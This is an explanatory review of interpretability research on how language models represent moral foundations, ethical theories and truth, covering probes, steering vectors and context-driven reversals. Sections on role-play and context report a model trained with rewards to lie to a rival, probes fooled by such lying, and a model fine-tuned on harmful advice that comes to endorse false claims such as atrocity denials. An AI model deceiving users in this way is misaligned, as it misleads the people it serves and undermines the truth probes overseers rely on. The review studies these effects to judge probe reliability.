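Many people condemn acts that may harm nobody, such as burning a flag in private or breaking a promise to someone who has died. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham explain such judgments with moral foundations theory, which holds that people have several distinct moral concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and (a later addition) liberty. The theory also predicts that these fall into two groups: care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold communities together.

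Other psychologists think that perceived harm explains most moral judgments, including those that seem to be about something else. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the evidence from people falls between these two views. Researchers often find several concerns in questionnaire responses, but people's scores on them are correlated.

If a language model represents every moral concern in the same way, its directions for the six foundations should coincide, with cosines near 1. If it represents them as unrelated topics, the cosines should be near 0. Intermediate cosines would mean that the directions partly overlap.

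### Six overlapping directions

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson measured these cosines in OLMo-2 1B. For each foundation, a probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones, each matched to a moral sentence in length, structure and topic. A loyalty probe, for example, detects whether a sentence concerns loyalty, not whether anyone in it behaves well. At one layer, the 15 cosines ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 and averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral concepts, which suggests partial overlap between the foundations.

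The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects the measured similarity. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53. The same problem made Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes look so alike. Giving every probe its own neutral sentences avoids this problem, so the 0.26 is not an artifact of the method.

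However, the non-moral concepts were sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. There is no reason to expect a direction for tense to resemble one for sentiment. A fairer comparison would use six concepts from one non-moral subject, such as six emotions. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part might reflect emotion rather than morality.

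The size of the shared part follows from the cosines. If k directions all have a cosine of c with each other, the best single axis accounts for this share of their total squared length:

share = (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

With k = 6 and c = 0.26, the share is 0.38, compared with 0.17 for unrelated directions. So about 60% of what the probes use is either specific to one foundation or noise.

Some of it is probably noise. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested, five for each foundation. The care direction from these scenarios had a cosine of 0.19 with the care direction from the original sentences, and the other foundations ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. With the same method, directions for different foundations within the original set had an average cosine of 0.41, so the choice of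 dataset mattered more than the choice of foundation. Five scenarios per foundation is a very small sample, but this result counts against the claim that each foundation has a consistent direction.

### Which foundations lie close together

The predicted groups do not appear in OLMo-2. Loyalty and authority have the highest cosine (0.33), as the theory predicts, but liberty and authority, which belong to different groups, are almost as close (0.32). To test the grouping as a whole, Reblitz-Richardson ranked it among all ten ways of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. It never ranked higher than fourth at any layer. Even first place would happen by chance one time in ten, so the test could not have confirmed the theory at the usual 5% level.

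Yu and colleagues studied five moral foundations, omitting liberty, in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each direction runs from the average state for breaches of social convention to the average state for breaches of one foundation, with about 200 short scenarios for each. Breaches of convention are a better control than neutral text because both sets of scenarios then describe someone breaking a norm.

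Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In the seven base models, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. These scores are low, especially since they come from the best layer for each model and foundation. In some models, the sign of the difference also changed between layers. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, posts about a foundation scored below the comparison posts at 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations. In the instruction-tuned version, this fell to 4%.

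Yu and colleagues also measured how far apart the foundations are, in units of the spread within each one. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the distance was 0.07 between loyalty and authority and 0.82 between sanctity and authority.

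They conclude that evidence from models supports the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions. Their results count against a single axis of harm, but if loyalty and authority barely separate and fairness is usually close to them, the models seem to have closer to three dimensions than five. They also caution that this geometry is not a test of how people think. Both studies found loyalty and authority close together, and neither found the theory's two groups. Their results differ on sanctity, which Reblitz-Richardson found in the same cluster as care at 10 of 16 layers. However, the cosines in OLMo-2 differ so little that its clusters deserve little weight.

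### Steering one foundation at a time

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues added them to hidden states while the models answered a moral questionnaire. Adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change in score was nearly proportional to the amount added or subtracted for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

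This is good evidence that the directions have some influence, but weaker evidence that the underlying structure is linear. Yu and colleagues chose the layer for each model by how well the scores responded, and any smooth function changes almost in proportion to a small enough change in its input. A higher care score also doesn't show that the vector acts on care in particular, since the vector might make the model agree more with moral statements of every kind.

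Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, checked for such spillover in Llama-3.1. Their vectors run from vice to virtue, for example from ignoring the animals in a shelter to volunteering to help them. After adding each vector, they used a probe to see which kinds of virtue and vice the hidden state resembled. The sanctity vector raised the probability of "virtuous, sanctity" by 0.31, and the care vector raised "virtuous, care" by 0.11. But the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probability of virtuous authority, and every vector lowered the probability of degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity. Fairness, loyalty and authority are the three foundations that Yu and colleagues found close together.

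Hu and colleagues then had the model continue neutral openings, such as one about an injured bird that has fallen from a tree. GPT-5 classified each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral. These are the shares it classified as virtuous:

| Foundation | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 92% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 90% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 87% |
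| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 61% |

The vectors clearly work, except that adding the loyalty vector hardly helps. Adding it at half the strength raised the share to 69%, so stronger steering was not always better. But the classification concerns virtue and vice in general, so a single vector for good and bad, like the one Liga and colleagues found, could produce most of this table without representing any foundation separately.

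### English and Chinese

A direction that represents loyalty itself should also work in another language. Hu and colleagues trained separate English and Chinese probes for the virtue and the vice of each foundation, ten categories in all, and tested them on the other language. They summarise each category by the difference

δ = accuracy from English to Chinese − accuracy from Chinese to English

A δ near zero means that the two accuracies are similar, whether both are high or both are low. Only degradation transferred well in both directions, while unfairness, loyalty and disobedience transferred poorly in both. The other six categories transferred better in one direction than the other. For care, the Chinese probes were about 28 percentage points more accurate on English than the English probes were on Chinese. For the virtue of sanctity, the English probes transferred better, by about 30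 points.

Hu and colleagues attribute these gaps to culture. They suggest, for instance, that the Chinese idea of care is broader than the English one because it includes the Confucian virtue of *ren*, or benevolence. But the gaps could also come from differences between the two sets of sentences. A language model wrote each set from a separate dictionary of moral words, rather than translating one into the other, and people did not check the sentences on a large scale. The Chinese set is also more than twice as large. Its examples of loyalty include an official who refuses bribes, which an English dictionary would more likely list under fairness. An English loyalty probe would miss this example even if the model being probed represented bribery identically in both languages.

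Accuracy also depends on a cutoff, so it can fall even when the direction still works. When Reblitz-Richardson applied probes trained on plain statements to short stories, the directions still scored the moral text above its neutral partner in over 90% of pairs, but the old cutoffs for authority and loyalty hardly worked. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so measuring it on translated sentences would better test how far the two languages agree.

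### From two foundations to a dilemma

Moral foundations can also conflict. Hu and colleagues give the example of a man who kills the scammer who stole his mother's life savings. The killing may count as loyalty, but it gravely violates care. If moral representations are compositional, the direction for such dilemmas should be predictable from the directions for loyalty and care.

Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In one dilemma about care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair of foundations, a probe trained to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences gave a dilemma direction m.

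The test asks how much of m lies in the plane spanned by the two foundation directions, a and b. All three have a length of 1. Since a and b overlap, the calculation first removes from b the part that lies along a, and rescales what is left:

b′ = (b − (a·b)a) / ‖b − (a·b)a‖

overlap = (m·a)² + (m·b′)²

An overlap of 1 means that m is a weighted sum of a and b, and an overlap of 0 means that m is perpendicular to both. For example, let a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.28, 0.96, 0) and m = (0.3, 0.2, 0.93). Removing the part of b along a leaves (0, 0.96, 0), which rescales to b′ = (0, 1, 0). The overlap is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. The remaining 0.87 comes from the third component of m, which is 0 for both foundations.

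The result was close to this. At the best layer for each pair, the average overlap was 0.118. All moral directions have something in common, so a random direction, which would score about 0.001, is too weak a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured each dilemma's overlap with pairs of foundations that it doesn't involve, which averaged 0.044. The overlap with the right pair was 2.7 times as large, though choosing the best layer inflates this ratio somewhat. Averaged over all layers, the overlaps were 0.091 and 0.039, a ratio of 2.3.

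Dilemmas that share a foundation also had more similar directions than dilemmas that don't, with average cosines of 0.273 and 0.196. The pattern held in OLMo-2 7B and in a mixture-of-experts model. So the model's representation of a dilemma draws on its two foundations, but they account for only about a tenth of it (an average overlap of 0.091). Using all six foundation directions raised the average overlap only to 0.109.

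Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents the conflict itself. The two foundations contribute almost equally to the part of m that lies in their plane, which is consistent with the model representing both claims without deciding between them. But the probes only had to separate dilemmas from neutral text, and every dilemma involves both foundations, so we would expect equal contributions whether or not the model had decided.

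Writing style is a simpler explanation, since the dilemmas are brief stories while the sentences for single foundations are plain statements. The dilemma directions formed a separate cluster from the foundation directions, but the separation disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lies within the space of the six foundations. The paper concludes that the separation probably reflects style.

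Noise must also account for a good part of the remainder. Each dilemma probe was trained on 16 pairs of sentences in a 2,048-dimensional space. Suppose the estimated dilemma direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true one, and each estimated foundation direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its true direction. A dilemma made up entirely of its two foundations would then score only about 0.7² × 0.8², or 0.31. Resampling the training data gave cosines of at least roughly this size, but resampled data overlap with the original, so the real errors may be larger.

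Stories in which two moral foundations recommend the same act would help separate these explanations. The remainder should shrink for such stories if it represents conflict, and stay the same if it comes from style or noise. Even a perfect overlap would not show how the model reaches a verdict, since a verdict can depend on the product of two features, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce.

### Rules and consequences

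Ethical theories offer ways to settle such conflicts. Some judge an act by whether it follows a rule, others by its consequences. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for this distinction in three open chat models. Each question asks whether an act is acceptable, after either citing a social rule or mentioning the outcomes for those involved. For each kind of question, the source benchmarks label half the acts acceptable and half unacceptable.

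Shi fitted one direction to the framing of the question and another to the verdict. Scores along the framing direction correlated with the framing at 0.88 to 0.98 and hardly at all with the verdict. Scores along the verdict direction correlated with the verdict at 0.86 to 0.91 and hardly at all with the framing scores. This counts against a single axis of strictness, on which mentioning a rule would look like a harsher judgment. However, much of the independence follows from the design, because every combination of framing and verdict is equally common, so knowing one doesn't help a probe predict the other.

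What the framing direction represents is less clear. On new questions from the same benchmarks, the framing probe was always right, but so was a classifier that only counted words. Shi then wrote 32 questions with new phrasings, half of them about law. These are the accuracies:

| Method | Benchmark questions | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Search for chosen keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 |
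| Counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counts of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |

The probe's accuracy of 0.594 is 19 out of 32, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. The keyword search got 24 right. With so few questions, neither score is precise, but they give little reason to think the probe detected anything beyond typical wording. When Shi held out one benchmark at a time, the probe also did no better than chance on the benchmark whose two kinds of question begin with the same words.

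The verdict direction has a similar problem. Its probe was perfect on the benchmark questions, but one of the models answered only 61% of them correctly. The model may have represented the correct answers without using them, or the probe may have relied on wording in the questions that correlated with the answers.

Adding the framing direction did change that model's judgments, more than twice as much as adding two random directions did. It mostly made the model more likely to call acts acceptable, whichever framing the question used. Shi argues that steering did more than increase approval in general, citing ten pairs of questions where the rule and the consequences support opposite verdicts. Steering corrected three answers to the rule questions and changed none to the consequence questions. But a general push toward approval could produce the same result if the model was less certain about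 the rule questions, and ten pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect. On prompts that suggested neither framing, a model's score along the framing direction was unrelated to whether its own reasoning appealed to rules or consequences. Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, which seems right.

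### Vectors for Kant and for utilitarianism

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested whether a steering vector can make a model reason within a particular ethical theory. They used Kantian deontology, which is based on rules, and act utilitarianism, in which only the amount of welfare an act produces matters. The two theories often support the same act for different reasons. For example, a Kantian would refuse to deceive a friend because deception treats a person merely as a means, while a utilitarian would refuse because the lie would do more harm than good.

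To build the Kantian vector, Xu and Sun gave three chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a set of moral problems with an instruction to apply Kantian ethics. They then gave the models the same problems with a neutral instruction to decide and explain why, and took the average difference between the hidden states. They built the utilitarian vector in the same way. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. The measure of success is

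selectivity = change in the intended theory's score − change in the rival theory's score

Suppose an answer initially scores 0.8 for both theories. If a Kantian instruction raises the Kantian score to 1.0 and lowers the utilitarian score to 0.1, its selectivity is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. If a vector raises both scores by 0.1, its selectivity is 0, although a test of the Kantian score alone would count it as a success.

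Selectivity averaged between 0.74 and 0.98 with instructions, but was close to zero in all three models with vectors. Xu and Sun had decided in advance that anything below 1/12 (about 0.083) would be too small to be useful, and the upper bounds for their main tests were between 0.02 and 0.05. At the stronger setting, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5 to 31% of cases, while the two instructions never did.

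The identical answers matter because the scores are not very reliable, and any judge that looks only at the problem and the answer must give two identical answers the same score. When a second language model scored some of the answers, its Kantian scores had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.34 with the first model's, although the second model's scores led to the same conclusions.

### The shared part and the specific part

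The two vectors have nearly the same effect because they are nearly the same vector, with an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.90. Any two vectors can be split into what they share and what distinguishes them:

s = (v_K + v_U) / 2

d = (v_K − v_U) / 2

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

For example, let the Kantian vector be (3, 1) and the utilitarian vector (3, −1). Then s is (3, 0) and d is (0, 1). Adding either vector moves the first number up by 3, and only the small change in the second number depends on the theory. If the two vectors have equal length and a cosine of c, the specific part accounts for this share of their squared length:

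share of d = (1 − c) / 2

In the example, c is 0.8 and the share is 0.1. In the three models, it was between 5 and 8%.

The shared part seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It was closer to the direction for an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to the direction for a paragraph of irrelevant text of the same length. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained it. It also extends beyond ethics, since the part shared by the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine of about 0.7 with it. Steering a model with the Kantian vector therefore mostly adds something like "apply a theory" and only weakly indicates which one.

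A possible remedy is to steer with d alone. At its natural size, d recovered about a tenth of the selectivity of an instruction, no more than a random vector as large as the full framework vectors. At four times its natural size, d recovered 19 to 43%, compared with at most 13% for a random vector of similar size. Increasing its size further damaged the answers. So d separates the two theories and has some effect, but it gives only weak control over the model.

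### Why instructions work better

An instruction stays in the prompt while the model writes its answer, so attention heads can use the tokens that mention duty or welfare when generating each new word. Xu and Sun instead added their vectors at the end of the prompt and at each word of the answer, so the same addition at every position has to replace everything the instruction would have contributed.

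They tested whether the last token of the prompt carries enough information to reproduce the effect of an ethical instruction. They ran the model on a neutral prompt and replaced that token's hidden state at every layer with the corresponding state from a prompt with a Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The model then assigned the same probabilities to its next word as it did under the real instruction. Yet the rest of the answer showed almost none of the instruction's selectivity, and the two theories often led to identical answers. The first word may be "Decision" under either theory, and when the model later generates its reasons, it attends to a prompt that mentions no theory.

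Vectors can separate other pairs of instructions. Xu and Sun used the same method for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, whose vectors had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice their natural size, the tone vectors recovered 25% to 40% of the selectivity of the corresponding instructions. Adding the same vector at every word may also suit a tone better than a Kantian argument, which needs different things at different points.

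These results do not contradict Shi, who contrasted rule questions directly with consequence questions. That contrast cancels the shared part and leaves something more like d. But Shi measured whether the model called an act acceptable, while Xu and Sun measured the reasons it gave, and a vector can change the verdict without making the model reason from a rule.

The split also suggests that steering toward a single moral foundation could work better than toward an ethical theory. If two foundation directions have a cosine between 0.26 and 0.41, the specific part accounts for 30 to 37% of their squared length, compared with 25 to 40% for the tone vectors. Vectors for care and authority might therefore pass the test that the Kantian and utilitarian vectors failed, if researchers score every answer for both foundations.

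## How context can reverse a judgment direction

The text around an act can change a judgment either by changing whether the act is wrong or by changing which answer the user is asking for. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is normally wrong, but not if you stopped on the way to pull someone out of a river. If there was no rescue, but the user says that it is opposite day and wants every answer reversed, the model should call the broken promise acceptable even though it is still wrong.

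| Context of the broken promise | Correct verdict | Requested answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | "Wrong" |
| It saved a life | Acceptable | "Acceptable" |
| Opposite day | Wrong | "Acceptable" |
| It saved a life, and it is opposite day | Acceptable | "Wrong" |

If a probe measures moral verdicts along a direction, its reading for a broken promise should reverse when breaking the promise saves a life. If the reading also reverses when the user says it is opposite day and expects inverted answers, the probe has failed, because it is detecting the answer the user wants rather than the moral verdict.

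### Reversal on opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues fitted their directions on yes-or-no questions with no other text before them. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. They then trained linear probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, one on factual questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and another on ethical questions. "Yes" was right for half of the questions, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the word.

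To track a direction through a conversation, they computed a margin. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, then

margin = sum over all questions of [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

Here is a made-up example with two questions:

| Question and answer | Score without context | Score on opposite day |
|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? No (right) | 3 | −1 |
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? Yes (wrong) | −2 | 2 |
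| Are you a language model? Yes (right) | 2 | 0 |
| Are you a language model? No (wrong) | −1 | 1 |

Without context the margin is 5 + 3 = 8, and on opposite day it is −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin means that, overall, the wrong answers score higher. If a conversation lowered all four scores by the same amount, the margin would stay the same, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

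In the opposite-day conversation's three short exchanges, the user gave the instruction and then asked two questions, which the scripted replies answered absurdly wrongly (one put the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica). The factual margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after these examples. The ethical margin also became negative. Both reversals appeared less clearly in a second model, Qwen3-14B, perhaps because it answered only 73 to 78% of the ethical questions correctly even without context.

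Gemma's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, so it mostly gave the wrong answers requested. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspected that their direction represented whichever answer was correct behaviour at the time. The reversal would then work as it did with negated sentences. If a probe responds to truth with strength a and to the requested answer with strength b, the gap between right and wrong answers is proportional to a + b normally and to a − b on opposite day, so it reverses when b is larger than a. Ordinary questions can't distinguish a from b, because the right answer is also the requested one.

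*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this reversal with a game. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. The requested answer in the rival conversations is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe detects the requested answer with an AUROC of 0.994 (1 − 0.006). A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation detected the truth perfectly.

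The model therefore still encoded the truth when the first probe reversed, although the prompt stated the secret value and the second probe may have read a stored copy of it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. But Jayabahu found another reason to distrust probes fitted only in ordinary contexts. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new conversations with the ally perfectly, but on the same conversations with the rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Further tests on ordinary conversations would not have shown which probe to trust.

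### A direction that survives opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues tried a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the factual questions, labeled with the true answers, to the probe's training data. This pushes the probe toward directions with a small b. They then gave Gemma two scripted conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model comes to discuss its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

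The new direction still reversed, but only for questions about the subject of the conversation. After the consciousness conversation, for example, the answer that the model does have subjective experiences scored as more factual than the answer that it does not. The margin for general facts stayed positive in both conversations. Gemma's accuracy when it answered for itself shows the same split:

| Questions | No context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
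|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

General facts appear stable in part because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe worked on general facts in these same conversations. However, the pattern was similar across the later layers. The consciousness result depends on counting "no" as the factual answer to whether the model has experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation mostly avoids this problem.

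Gemma's representations changed in about the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with the model itself, so the reversal does not depend on a script from elsewhere. Model size seems to matter more, since the effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Adding a direction fitted to activations from just before the answer made Gemma answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras when nothing came before them, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the direction had a similar effect with and without the preceding conversation, so a direction that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

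Lampinen and colleagues tested the ethics direction only on opposite day. They did not fit a more robust version or follow it through a long conversation. Its reversal is therefore good evidence that a simple ethics probe can fail to distinguish the moral verdict from the requested answer, but it does not show whether a long conversation defending theft would reverse a more robust probe.

### Expected answers, roles and changed assessments

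A reversed direction has at least three possible interpretations. The direction may encode the answer that fits the context, or it may encode the view of a character the model is playing. The model's own assessment may also have changed, in whatever sense a model has one.

To separate the expected answer from a character's view, von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts about a character who believes something false but isn't instructed to say it. In one example, Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not reveal this. In Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier truth and deception probes still ranked true answers above false ones, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 1. Most of these probes fell far below chance when obeying an instruction meant answering falsely, so their scores seem to depend much more on instructions than on a character's private beliefs.

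The preceding conversation, as well as instructions, can affect which answer is appropriate. Training a probe on opposite-day prompts may teach it to ignore one kind of instruction without preparing it for a conversation in which the model has praised chakras for several pages. The reversals in conversation could reflect the expected answer or the role the model is playing.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role interpretation over a change in the model's beliefs, and three of their results support this:

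- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- After the chakras conversation, one further exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.
- Science fiction stories about a civilisation inside the sun and a conscious language model changed the margin far less than the conversations did. Reading strange claims is apparently not enough if the text presents them as fiction.

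A changed assessment should last longer than a role. It should survive a challenge and influence the model's reasoning about other things. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested for this with historical characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. They scaled truth scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, then asked whether it was sure. These are their results for Llama-3.3-70B:

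| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the researchers trained the model on a narrow set of bad advice, which made it harmful in many other areas. The rise in that row is for false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, and this result comes closest to a change in the model's assessment. By contrast, when the model played a character based on a prompt or a few examples, its statements changed but its truth scores hardly moved. After light training, the model often withdrew a false claim when challenged, while still speaking as the character.

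It is unclear why long conversations reversed Gemma's factual direction when prompts for historical characters barely moved Llama's. The two studies used different models, contexts and training data for the probes. Lampinen and colleagues also scored the model's own answers, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's message, although Sturgeon and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they scored the statements in the model's reply instead.

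A more decisive experiment would run one probe on the same questions while the model plays a role and after it drops the role, then on a different question whose answer depends on the disputed claim. For ethics, the model could be asked whether theft is wrong, and later whether a thief owes the owner an apology. A score that returns to normal when the role ends would indicate that the model was only playing a role, while a changed assessment would be indicated if the score stayed reversed and the model used the reversed judgment in its later reasoning.

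### Premises that change what is true

A truth direction should sometimes respond to context, as when a story establishes its own facts. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses the example hypothesis that days in New York are shortest in December. If this hypothesis follows the premise that December is not in New York's winter, a model could score it by ignoring the premise, assuming the premise is true, or weighting the premise by its plausibility. None of these methods is a mistake, but each would produce a different score.

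One experiment tested probes on science questions with premises that supported or contradicted a hypothesis. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without any premises gave supported hypotheses an average probability of 0.78 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.59 when it called the same premise incorrect. For contradicted hypotheses, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41, in that order. The probe's direction therefore responds sensibly to relevant context, even though it was fitted without any.

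The probe also responded to context that should not matter. Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters in each premise with random ones and compared the effects:

error = |p(after scrambled premise) − p(alone)| / |p(after real premise) − p(alone)|

If a real premise moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and a scrambled one moves it to 0.65, the error is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. For the probe trained without premises, the average error was about 1. Scrambled premises moved its scores about as much as real ones did, so a change in score does not necessarily mean that the direction reflects the meaning of the added sentence. Training with premises reduced the average error to about 0.5.

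Some evidence also suggests that models use these directions when they draw conclusions. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the hidden states of a premise toward "false" along the truth direction. This lowered the probabilities of hypotheses that the premise supported, by at most about ten percentage points, and raised the probabilities of hypotheses that it contradicted.

Context can also rotate the direction itself. For single statements, *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the angle between the direction that separates true from false answers with context and the one that separates them without it. The two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and more alike in the middle ones. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, evidence that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the direction 13 to 22 degrees further than random text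 did. Evidence that agreed with the model's knowledge rotated it at most 2 degrees further than random text, and sometimes less than random text. Conflict with prior knowledge therefore seems to affect the direction more than relevant information alone does.

### Details that change what is right

For moral judgments, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) comes closest to testing contexts that change the correct verdict. The study used 302 dilemmas in which someone can follow a moral rule or break it, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. It added one of three kinds of detail to each dilemma, which made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit ("to prevent greater loss of life"), described suffering vividly ("terrified screams"), or replaced strangers with the person's own family.

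Without added details, 19 of 22 models mostly followed the rules. Each of the three kinds of detail made models more likely to break them, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, explicit benefits had the largest effect, followed by vivid suffering and then family ties. The order was reversed for the 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas. Family ties shifted their judgments by 12 points, suffering by 11 and benefits by 8. Models that followed the rules more strictly before the details were added shifted about as much as the others.

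An average shift of 10 points could mean that every judgment moved a little or that one in ten reversed completely. The study also has no control for morally irrelevant additions, which is a serious gap given how much scrambled premises change the outputs of truth probes. Whether the added details change the correct verdict is also debatable. They leave the outcome of each act the same, so a utilitarian should already have counted the lives saved, and a strict believer in rules would not change their verdict because of them. Family ties matter only on some moral theories. Missing lunch to save a stranger from a river is a much clearer case of context changing the verdict.

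Sauter and Schirmer also computed a vector for each kind of detail from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the hidden state for the original dilemma from the state for the expanded one and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the detail had made rule-breaking more likely. On 32 new dilemmas, subtracting this vector cancelled or even reversed the detail's effect, and adding it strengthened the effect. The model's scores on standard tests of general ability fell by only 1 to 3 points.

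One vector can control how strongly a detail affects the model's choice. But it may not represent the detail itself, because the weighting favours differences that accompany more rule-breaking. The vector could simply push the model toward breaking rules. Sauter and Schirmer also did not fit a verdict direction, so their experiment can't show whether such a direction responds to a justified exception. To test that, researchers could fit a direction on plain acts and apply it to cases like the four broken promises, with clear exceptions, irrelevant details and opposite-day instructions in every combination. If the direction represents verdicts, the projection onto it would reverse for the rescue and stay the same for everything else.
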